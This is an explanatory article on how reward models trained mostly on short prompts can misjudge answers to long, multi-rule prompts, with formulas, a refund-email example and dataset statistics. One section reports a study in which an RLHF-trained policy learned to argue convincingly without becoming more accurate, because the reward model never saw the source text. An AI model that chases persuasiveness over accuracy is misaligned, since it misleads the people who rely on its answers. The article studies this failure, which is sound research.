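# Short-prompt bias in reward models: why training on short prompts can fail on long, multi-part instructions

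## Reward models and what short-prompt bias means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how highly people would rate the response. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training. The developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and then tune the language model towards responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

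Short-prompt bias is a loss of reward quality on long or many-part prompts, caused by training and testing the reward model mostly on short ones. The term is not established, and most of the relevant research appears under other names, such as long-context reward modelling. "Prompt" here means everything the language model receives before it answers: the user's request, any earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a developer or company places before the user's messages. A customer's one-line question to a support assistant may therefore be part of a prompt that is several pages long.

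### From human comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which remains the textbook version. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they trained the language model against the reward model's scores.

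Each record in such preference data consists of a prompt, two or more responses, and a note of which response the labeller preferred. The records are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They also leave out some of what the labeller knew. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces with a five-point scale that allows a tie and an eight-point scale that forces a choice, but developers commonly reduce either one to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A chosen response may also be incorrect, because the labeller only has to prefer it to the alternative shown. If one answer breaks two of a company's rules and the other breaks five, the record marks the first as chosen but doesn't include which rules decided the choice.

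Long prompts slow down human labelling. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 6,000-token document is roughly 4,500 words. A careful labeller needs 15 minutes or more to read that before comparing responses. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotation as infeasible at scale for tasks such as automated research, where the record of the work can exceed 10,000 tokens.

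To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers y1:

P(y1 preferred to y2 given x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives y1 a score of 2.0 and y2 a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person prefers y1 is about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same prediction because the difference is still 1.

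Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from this formula. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). In the example it is 0.31 if the labeller chose y1 and 1.31 if the labeller chose y2, so the training procedure makes a larger correction when the scores have the pair in the wrong order. The procedure then minimises the average:

Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))], averaged over all records (x, chosen, rejected) in the dataset D

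Because the loss is an average over D, a kind of prompt that never occurs in D adds nothing to it, and training does not directly optimise the reward model's scores for such prompts. Any accuracy the model has on them must come from generalisation.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, because that amount cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Two responses that each score 2.0 on different prompts are therefore not necessarily equal in quality. A reward model also cannot flag a prompt as too hard by lowering every response's score by the same amount, because the differences between scores don't change.

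### How the score shapes the finished model

In reinforcement learning the model under training is called the policy (the word has nothing to do with company rules). The training program gives the policy a prompt, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Left alone, this process tends to find responses that score well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty:

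maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But it only compares how the two models would reply to the same prompt. If that prompt is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the scores can be unreliable even when the penalty is zero.

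Best-of-N is a simpler use of the same scores. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With four responses scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it keeps the first. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* distinguishes best-of-N, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the winning responses. Best-of-N makes it easy to see what a reward model does because the candidates are fixed and the scores only determine which one is chosen. If at least one of the N responses follows the rules but the system returns one that breaks a rule, the error came from the reward model.

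Researchers usually report a reward model's quality as accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy" in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, since developers care about how the finished model behaves and a pairwise test measures only one of the tools used to produce it. Accuracy is an even less reliable guide when the test pairs use short prompts and the finished model will face long ones.

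### Classifier reward models, judge models and implicit rewards

The reward model described so far is a classifier reward model, which outputs one number for each response. It is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the final hidden state, the list of numbers computed at the last token, into a score. Both the prompt's requirements and the response's content must be recoverable from that list. The score combines instruction following with tone, format, accuracy and taste, so a broken rule can lower it and a warm closing sentence can raise it again.

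A judge model, also known as a generative reward model, is a language model that writes out a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt that tells the model to compare two assistants' answers to a user's question, explain its reasoning briefly, and end with a code for the first answer, the second or a tie. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) covers a version with no written explanation, in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdict tokens, and a version in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Written reasoning lets a judge go through a company's rules one at a time, which a classifier can't do. But the judge's input is longer, because in a pairwise comparison it includes the judging instructions, the whole original prompt and both responses.

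Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy trained with the KL penalty already determines a reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = β × log(policy's probability of y given x / reference model's probability of y given x)

With β = 0.1, a response that training has made 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30. If training has left the probability unchanged, the implicit reward is zero. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) argues that the quality of such a reward depends on the language model used to compute it. It also depends on the prompts, because the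 DPO loss is still an average over D, and a dataset of one-line requests leaves the same gap in that loss.

### A refund email, short and long

In an invented example that later sections return to, someone giving a sales demonstration types "Write a polite refund email." Almost any courteous message with a plausible refund in it would satisfy this request.

A homeware shop then buys the assistant for its support desk. Its system prompt contains 12 requirements, where a requirement is one demand that a reader could check (papers often call it a constraint):

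1. Write in the customer's language.
2. Address the customer by title and surname.
3. Quote the order number.
4. Apologise exactly once.
5. Stay under 80 words.
6. State the amount in the currency of the purchase.
7. Offer only the remedy that the refund policy allows.
8. Do not promise a date.
9. Do not ask for the return of a damaged item.
10. Do not mention other customers.
11. Invite the customer to reply with questions.
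12. Sign as "Customer Care".

The shop's refund policy comes below these and is 6,000 tokens long. Under a clause about two thirds of the way through, customers who report damage to a sale item more than 14 days after delivery get store credit instead of a card refund. Earlier in the conversation, Ms Hale mentioned that she bought a $40 lamp in the spring sale and that it arrived on 3 March. On 25 March she writes that the base is cracked and asks what the shop will do.

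Answer A:

> Dear Ms Hale, I am sorry that the lamp in order 48213 arrived with a cracked base. We will add $40 in store credit to your account, and you need not send the lamp back. If you have any questions, please reply to this email. Kind regards, Customer Care

Answer B:

> Dear Ms Hale, I am sorry that the lamp in order 48213 arrived with a cracked base. We will refund the full $40 to your payment card, and you need not send the lamp back. If you have any questions, please reply to this email. Kind regards, Customer Care

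Both answers are fluent and satisfy 11 of the requirements, but Answer B breaks the seventh. As a reply to the short demonstration prompt, B is if anything the better email, because it contains a refund. Suppose a reward model sensibly scores B at 2.0 and A at 1.0 for that prompt, but gives the same scores when the shop's full prompt comes first. Best-of-N would then select B and send Ms Hale the wrong offer, and reinforcement learning would make card refunds more likely in cases like hers.

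### What makes a prompt long

The shop's prompt is long in three ways that can occur separately, and a reward model could handle one but fail on another.

A prompt can be long because it contains many tokens, even if it asks for very little, as when a user attaches a contract and asks for its end date. The difficulty is finding the relevant clause among thousands of irrelevant words. Tang and colleagues work mainly with this kind of length. Each of their test items pairs a question and a context of up to 128,000 tokens with a set of responses. They criticize existing reward models for focusing on qualities of the response, such as helpfulness and safety, and neglecting its consistency with the context.

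It also has many requirements, which can fit into very little space. The 12 rules above take fewer than 100 words, so the text is easy to find. Ranking responses is harder, because a response can keep or break each rule, and the reward has to put the 4,096 possible combinations in a sensible order. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors assess finished outputs, the form included one yes-or-no item for whether the output satisfied the constraint in the instruction. One item is enough for a limit of two paragraphs, but for the shop's prompt it would not show which rules an answer broke.

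Finally, the prompt has layers written by different parties at different times, including a system prompt, a document, earlier turns and a current request. Spotting the error in answer B requires the seventh rule from the system prompt, the clause from the refund policy, and the sale and delivery date from an earlier message. Layers can also conflict even in a prompt of a few dozen words, as they would if Ms Hale asked for a firm date and the system prompt forbade giving one. Ordinary data preparation can tilt a dataset towards prompts with few earlier turns. Lambert notes that developers often make each turn of a conversation into a separate training prompt. A five-turn conversation then yields five prompts, only one of which includes all four earlier exchanges.

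### What counts as short-prompt bias

A reward model has short-prompt bias only if training on short prompts causes it to do worse on long ones. It may also do worse because long prompts are harder, for people as well as for models. The cleanest evidence for the bias would come from testing two reward models on long prompts when the models differ only in the prompts in their training data. If a developer makes a judge model by instructing an existing language model to compare answers, without training it on preference pairs, its mistakes on long prompts may come from a general weakness with long inputs.

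A gap in the training data also doesn't guarantee a failure. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed some instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Reward models might generalize from short prompts to long ones in the same way, but how well they do so has to be measured.

Short-prompt bias is also easy to confuse with response-length bias, a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models for response-length bias and found length effects in all of them, though several newer ones penalized wordy answers instead. Short-prompt bias concerns the length and complexity of the prompt, x, rather than the length of the answer, y. It can do damage even when the competing answers are equally long, as answers A and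 B are at 49 words each.

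## Prompts in training, demonstrations and leaderboards compared with prompts in use

The demonstration prompt in the refund example is five words long, and the homeware shop's prompt is more than 4,500. Prompts in most published preference data are much closer in length to the demonstration prompt. The exact gap depends on how a dataset's prompt length is measured, because some statistics cover only the user's latest message and others cover everything the model receives.

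### Prompt lengths in preference data

*Llama 2* (2023) reports prompt lengths for Meta's own 1.4 million human comparisons and for seven public datasets. Meta's prompts averaged 31.4 tokens, or about 24 words, while the average over all eight datasets was 108.2 tokens. Prompts were longest in the summarisation data, averaging 336 tokens, and in the data from online forums, averaging about 200.

The caption to these figures defines a prompt as including any earlier dialogue, but the numbers for Meta's multi-turn data don't fit that definition. In the single-turn datasets, the prompt and response add up to the whole example (336.0 + 35.1 = 371.1 tokens for summarisation). In Meta's data they add up to 265.5 tokens, while the average example has 798.5. The other 533 tokens are presumably earlier turns, so the prompt figure seems to count only one user message. Subtracting the response from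 the example gives about 564 tokens, a better estimate of everything the reward model read before the response.

The preference data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has the same pattern. Meta lists an average of 44.5 tokens per prompt, but the average example has 1,041.6 tokens and the average response has 284.0, which leaves about 758 for the whole prompt.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the length of the whole context in characters. NVIDIA released the dataset, which has 40,476 comparisons with an average context of 2,638 characters, up from 711 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. English text has roughly four characters per token, though the ratio differs for code and for languages such as Chinese.

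| Preference data | Turns | Published prompt length | What the figure counts | Whole prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful, in *Llama 2* | 3.0 | 17.7 tokens | apparently one user message | about 163 |
| OpenAI Summarize, in *Llama 2* | 1.0 | 336.0 tokens | whole prompt | 336 |
| Meta's own data, in *Llama 2* | 3.9 | 31.4 tokens | apparently one user message | about 564 |
| Meta's own data, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3.8 | 44.5 tokens | apparently one user message | about 758 |
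| HelpSteer2-Preference, in Wang and colleagues | 2.8 | 711 characters | whole prompt | about 180 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, in Wang and colleagues | 3.5 | 2,638 characters | whole prompt | about 660 |

Prompts have therefore become longer, but the estimates in the last column still overstate how much people ask for. In the Llama 3 data, an average exchange has 44.5 tokens from the user and 284.0 from the model. If earlier exchanges are similar to the last one, about 86% of the conversation history is text that a model wrote. A reward model trained on such data receives several hundred tokens before each response, but few of them are part of a requirement.

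Averages also don't show how long the longest prompts are. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the standard deviation is 3,579 characters, larger than the mean, so some contexts are several times the average length. But Wang and colleagues capped contexts at 2,000 words, and the shop's refund policy alone would exceed that. They took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two collections of people's conversations with chatbots, which are unlikely to contain many companies' standing instructions.

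These figures cover only what developers have published. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. The prompts used to train the leading commercial models could be much longer.

### Why labelled prompts stay short

Labellers often write the prompts themselves. For Llama 2, Meta asked each labeller to write a prompt and then choose between two responses to it. A labeller can invent a question in seconds but could need hours to invent a support desk's rules and refund policy, and either prompt yields only one comparison at first.

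Meta did collect some more detailed prompts for Llama 3. It asked annotators to write system prompts and then check whether the model kept following them throughout a conversation. The published example, a little over 200 words long, sets up a meal planner for a family of seven. It contains more than ten requirements, such as planning three days by default, providing a grocery list once the plan is approved and keeping weekday meals quick. Meta included this data in its general English category, where the average prompt was 36.4 tokens. Either prompts like the meal planner were rare, or the average excludes system prompts.

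NVIDIA's researchers found a related gap while preparing *HelpSteer* (2023). Open Assistant, a public project that collected chatbot data from volunteers, had received few prompts for rewriting, summarisation, classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text. The researchers thought volunteers might find these tasks less appealing because a reference text makes the prompt longer and more complex. They added prompts for all five tasks to their own dataset.

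Paying people makes up for the task's lack of appeal, but it is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over roughly six weeks, and expects teams to throw out much of the first batches. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge every comparison and write a short justification. With that many judges, 40,000 comparisons on prompts as long as the shop's, which take each person 15 minutes to read, would require 30,000 to 50,000 hours of reading. Contexts of HelpSteer3-Preference's average length would require roughly 3,300 to 5,500 hours. Labellers could save time by judging many conversations under the same system prompt, but the dataset would then contain few distinct system prompts.

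Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion about the example answers used to fine-tune Llama 3. They call human annotation of long contexts "largely impractical" because reading them is tedious and slow, so they generated most of the long examples with earlier versions of the model. Long examples made up only 0.11% of the fine-tuning examples but about 5% of the tokens, because they averaged about 38,000 tokens each.

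Meta used only short contexts in the preference stage, which used DPO. It found no harm to long-context performance as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long-context tasks, and suspected this was because DPO had fewer training steps. This suggests that short preference data doesn't always cause damage. But Meta tested how well the finished model handled long inputs, not how accurately a separate reward model scores them, and a model can find a fact in a long document and still break one of 12 rules.

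Even when training reward models for long inputs, researchers have relied on short examples. Tang and colleagues took 80,000 of the roughly 86,300 examples in one training stage from two existing short-context preference datasets.

Quality checks may make the average prompt in the data even shorter. Wang and colleagues removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed strongly, since the task might have been too subjective or some annotators might have missed something important. People are more likely to miss something in a long prompt, so this check could remove long prompts more often than short ones. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. It would have discarded answers A and B in the refund example if the labeller had thought the difference between them slight.

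### Length limits in training code

A labelled long prompt may still never reach the reward model. Training has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token of the prompt and both responses, so developers set a maximum length. They can then drop longer examples or cut them to fit.

Many of these limits are low. In late 2025 the reward-model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, had a default limit of 1,024 tokens and dropped pairs in which either sequence was longer. The average example in Llama 3's preference data, at 1,041.6 tokens, would have exceeded that limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) applied the same limit to MultiPref, a public preference dataset, which reduced it from 10,461 comparisons to 9,846. Only 6% of the comparisons were lost, so the dataset contained few long examples.

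Length limits also apply to data intended for business use. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released about 4.5 million preference pairs for teaching models to call software tools, which companies need for automated agents. Each prompt contains the conversation so far and a catalogue of the available tools. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on samples of this data with DPO, they dropped every example above 2,048 tokens. Such a limit mainly excludes examples with many tools or long histories. The length statistics of a released dataset can therefore overstate the length of the examples a particular model learned from.

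Truncating a prompt can do more harm than dropping the whole pair. Suppose a labeller reads the shop's full prompt and correctly prefers answer A, which offers store credit. If the code drops the pair, the reward model learns nothing from it. If the code keeps only the last 2,048 tokens, it removes the 12 rules and the store-credit clause, which is about 2,000 tokens from the end of the refund policy. Because the record still marks A as chosen, training would push the reward model to prefer store credit over a card refund, although nothing in the remaining text supports that choice. Enough records like this could teach the model to prefer store credit in general, which would be wrong for most customers.

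### A case of silent truncation

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-ran the paper's code to build on this work and found that the code had removed most of the text the models needed. They described the problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on the ICLR Blogposts site.

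The main experiment used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long stories. The policy received a story, a question and two possible answers, and had to pick an answer and argue for it. But the code cut each story after 482 tokens, partly because Llama 2, the model in the experiment, could take at most 4,096 tokens. That maximum is still more than eight times the limit in the code.

The three researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained the answer to the question. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. This is one model's judgement, but GPT-4o picked the correct answer from the full story at least 92% of the time, so it could evidently do the task.

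The reward model received even less information: the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. It could not check whether an argument was true, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. The policy's reward rose during training while its accuracy fell slightly, so a team watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. The researchers became suspicious because their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases.

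A second experiment, on programming problems, had a milder form of the fault. Its code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which truncated 30% to 35% of them.

To see how much the missing text mattered, the researchers reran the QuALITY experiment and gave the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing.

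They then kept the new model and the reasoning step but went back to giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. However, even with the text missing, the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy, as it had in the original experiment. The new model or the reasoning step must have made this difference, but the researchers did not test the two separately. They also repeated only the version with a general reward model, trained on votes from a public chatbot leaderboard, and not the version with a reward model trained for this task. Each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days, which illustrates why developers shorten prompts.

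The original paper defended the limited information as a deliberate design choice, since people who check a model's work often cannot read a long source either. It also said that truncation is common in popular training frameworks. If so, other projects may have the same problem without knowing it.

The case isn't short-prompt bias in the strict sense, because the reward model never received the long text. But a reward model that receives a whole document and doesn't use it would give the policy the same incentive.

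### Prompts in working applications

Developers who build on language models send much longer prompts than labellers write. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, published a study of about 100 trillion tokens of traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. In under two years, the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, which is about eight times the estimate for Llama 3's preference data. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its traffic is not a sample of all use, and token counts don't measure how many requirements a prompt contains.

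*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) counted the requirements in prompts for 50 agents. Forty of the agents' system prompts came from public code repositories, including prompts from the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. The other ten came from industrial systems that together handled about 300 requests a day. The system prompts were real, but GPT-4o drafted the user requests, about 20 for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them to resemble real cases.

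The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630. (Elsewhere in the paper the average is about 1,700 tokens, which would be a quarter shorter.) They contain 11.9 requirements on average, almost exactly as many as the shop's system prompt. In IFEval, the most widely used test of instruction following, the average prompt has about 40 words and 1.5 requirements. The system prompts in SysBench, which come from real user logs, average 521 words and 2.4 requirements.

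Real system prompts also contain kinds of rules that simple requests rarely have. Qi and colleagues report that about 43% of requirements in real applications are conditional, meaning they apply only in certain circumstances, like the shop's rule about damaged sale items. About a quarter of the instructions also include a rule about other rules, such as a rule for which of two others takes priority. To score a response to such a prompt, a reward model must first determine which rules apply.

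Qi and colleagues tested 15 language models and report two scores for each. One is the share of individual requirements that a model satisfied, and the other is the share of instructions it followed perfectly:

| Model | Requirements satisfied | Instructions followed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 22.2% |
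| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.3% | 20.9% |

GPT-4o had scored 87.0% on IFEval. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-5 passed 77.9% of conversations on AdvancedIF, a different test with up to 20 criteria per conversation. The lengths and requirement counts in AGENTIF are less outdated, because they describe what developers ask of a model.

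The failures must be concentrated in some instructions, while others are fairly easy. If a model satisfied each requirement with a probability of 59.8%, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 12 only about 0.2% of the time, but o1-mini followed whole instructions 26.9% of the time. Some conditional rules don't apply to a given request, which makes perfect answers easier, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. Length is probably one factor, since every model's share of perfectly followed instructions was close to zero above 6,000 words.

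Conditional rules were especially difficult. o1-mini satisfied 37.5% of them, compared with 59.8% of the plainly stated requirements. To find out why, the researchers removed the condition from conditional requirements that four of the models had failed. In more than 30% of these cases the model then succeeded, which suggests it had misjudged whether the rule applied. In the refund example, a model that missed the 14-day condition would make the same mistake as answer B.

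This evidence doesn't establish that training on short prompts caused the failures. Llama 3.1 70B, which belongs to the family whose preference data is in the first table, perfectly followed fewer instructions than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published its preference data. Long instructions in AGENTIF also tend to be more complex, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of the number of requirements. Kutomanov reviews experiments that do, because researchers vary only the number of rules.

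### Voting leaderboards and the Llama 4 Maverick case

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to tune for short prompts. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site ranks models using these votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. People who drop in to compare two chatbots have little reason to paste in long material, such as a company's refund policy. The average prompt was about 95 tokens long, and most conversations ended after one exchange.

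Arena also publishes a separate ranking for queries of 500 tokens or more. This is a useful check, but a 500-token prompt is less than a tenth as long as the shop's. Voters on long prompts have as much to read as paid labellers, but they are unpaid and don't have to check every requirement before they vote.

A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have an incentive to tune models to what Arena's users ask and like. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will get a higher rank partly by luck. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts from 23.5% to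 49.9%.

That experiment is good evidence that training on prompts like those in a test raises the score on that test. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model trained on Arena data also learns the typical topics, phrasing and difficulty of Arena's prompts and the typical tastes of its voters.

The Llama 4 Maverick case is harder to interpret. In April 2025 Meta announced that Maverick had reached second place on the leaderboard with a score of 1417. The ranked version was experimental. Meta said it was "optimized for conversationality", and it differed from the model that developers could download. Users noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when the site later added it.

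Both versions of Maverick answered the same kinds of prompts from the same kinds of voters, so the released model's lower rank reflects how it did on Arena's mostly short prompts. The ranks therefore don't show that a model did well on short prompts and badly in business use. The most visible difference between the two versions was in the style and length of their responses, which is closer to response-length bias than to short-prompt bias. To find out whether tuning for Arena made Maverick worse at following long prompts with many requirements, researchers would have to compare both versions on such prompts.

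## How a reward model learns to judge answers without reading the prompt

A reward model receives the whole prompt when it scores a response, but the training loss doesn't require it to use the prompt. The faulty reward model in the refund example scored answer B at 2.0 and answer A at 1.0 for both the five-word demonstration prompt and the shop's full prompt, so the difference in scores depended only on the answers. A reward model with this fault can still look accurate if most of its training and test prompts are short.

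### Splitting the reward into two parts

The reward can be written as a sum:

r(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y)

Here g(y) is the prompt-independent score, the part that stays the same for response y whatever the prompt. Courtesy, fluency, length and tidy formatting can raise it. The second term, h(x, y), depends on the prompt and the response together, such as whether an email offers the remedy that a refund policy allows. For the faulty reward model, g(B) is one point higher than g(A), and h is the same for both answers. A reward model with the same g would still rank the answers correctly if, for the shop's prompt, h were more than one point higher for A than for B.

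The formula alone doesn't determine how much of a reward belongs to each term, because adding an amount to g(y) and subtracting it from h(x, y) leaves the total unchanged. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for dividing the reward in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. Using a response's average reward over many prompts as g would be simpler, but it can mislead because rewards for different prompts have no common scale. In the paper's example, one response scores 1,000,000 for one prompt in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another scores 0 for that prompt and 1 for the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better for 99.9% of prompts.

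Mao and colleagues therefore average preferences instead of rewards. For two responses y1 and y2, write Δr(x) for the difference r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). The prompt-independent difference Δg is the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x) − Δg) = 1/2

Once Δg is subtracted, the reward model favours neither response on average, and any remaining preference depends on the particular prompt. The left-hand side falls steadily as Δg rises, so a program can find the right value by bisection, without training a second model.

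Suppose the average covers only the two refund prompts, weighted equally. The faulty reward model puts B one point ahead for both, so Δg is 1 and h contributes nothing. A reward model that puts B one point ahead for the demonstration prompt and one point behind for the shop's prompt has a Δg of 0, so its preference comes entirely from h.

The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Ideally, each prompt's weight reflects how likely it was to produce those two responses. When this can't be calculated, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among random prompts from the dataset. They acknowledge that a sum may not describe every reward model well, so they don't use the prompt-related part alone as a score.

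To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with other prompts from the data. The differences between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values, so the model tended to prefer the same response by a similar margin even when both responses had been written for a different prompt. The model had seen these pairs during training, so it may have partly memorised which responses people preferred, and the effect could be weaker for new pairs.

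### Why training favours the prompt-independent score

In preference data, a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. Because the data rarely includes the same pair with a second prompt that reverses the preference, the reward model can reduce its loss by learning which response is generally better. Both responses also tend to be on topic, so the model can usually rank them without testing whether they address the request.

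Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. They also show that if a superficial feature and real quality are perfectly correlated, the data cannot reveal which one determines people's choices. Short prompts can come close to this situation. For example, a generally good email is nearly always a good answer to "Write a polite refund email".

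The Bradley-Terry loss can then slow learning about the prompt. The correction for each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is the preferred response's lead in score. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.12 when g already puts the preferred response two points ahead, so such a pair contributes little to learning h. Pairs that g gets wrong still lead to large corrections, with a factor of 0.88 when the preferred response is two points behind. A reward model can therefore learn to use the prompt if there are enough of these pairs and their labels are consistent.

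### How an average score hides the fault

An invented example shows how much the mix of prompts matters. Suppose general quality picks the preferred answer in 85% of pairs with short prompts but only 50% of pairs with long prompts, where specific requirements decide. A prompt-blind scorer uses general quality alone. If 95% of test prompts are short, its accuracy is

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.8325, or 83.25%

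A scorer that is equally good on short prompts and perfect on long ones would reach 85.75%, just 2.5 points more. In a business application where 80% of prompts are long, the same two scorers would perform very differently:

| Mix of prompts | Prompt-blind scorer | Scorer that reads long prompts perfectly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% short, 5% long | 83.25% | 85.75% | 2.5 points |
| 20% short, 80% long | 57% | 97% | 40 points |

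The first mix can lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model. If further tuning raised the prompt-blind scorer's accuracy on short prompts from 85% to 88%, its test average would be 86.1%, higher than the 85.75% of the scorer that reads long prompts perfectly. But the prompt-blind scorer would still be right only 57.6% of the time in the business application.

In 100,000 training pairs with the first mix, judging by general quality picks the wrong answer in 16,750, of which 14,250 have short prompts and 2,500 have long ones. Some of these errors come from inconsistent labels. To learn from the 2,500 pairs with long prompts, the reward model must find the requirement that decided each pair, which may differ from one pair to the next.

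The 50% figure is a strong assumption. A model that writes better answers probably also follows more instructions, so general quality should often help somewhat in judging answers to long prompts. If general quality picked out the right answer 70% of the time, the prompt-blind scorer would reach 73% in the business application. But judging by quality alone could also do worse than chance where a company's rules forbid things that people usually like. For example, most customers would prefer a card refund to store credit and a firm date to none, but the homeware shop's rules and refund policy don't allow Ms Hale to be offered a card refund or a firm date.

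Reporting accuracy separately for short and long prompts would expose the fault, provided the test includes enough long ones. A test of 1,000 pairs with the first mix has only 50 long prompts, so a measured accuracy of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Removing the question

A more direct test is to delete the prompt and see whether the scores change. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct rather than predict which of two responses people would prefer. Outcome reward models score the solution as a whole, while process reward models score each step. For the latter, the researchers used the score of the last step.

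They generated 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much the scores changed when they altered the input. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half or all of the solution's steps. It also changed the ranking of the solutions least. The researchers then used best-of-N to test whether these changes affected which solution the reward model selected. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests. "Wrong question" means they paired each solution with a question from another problem.

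| Reward model | N | No selection | With question | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 4 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
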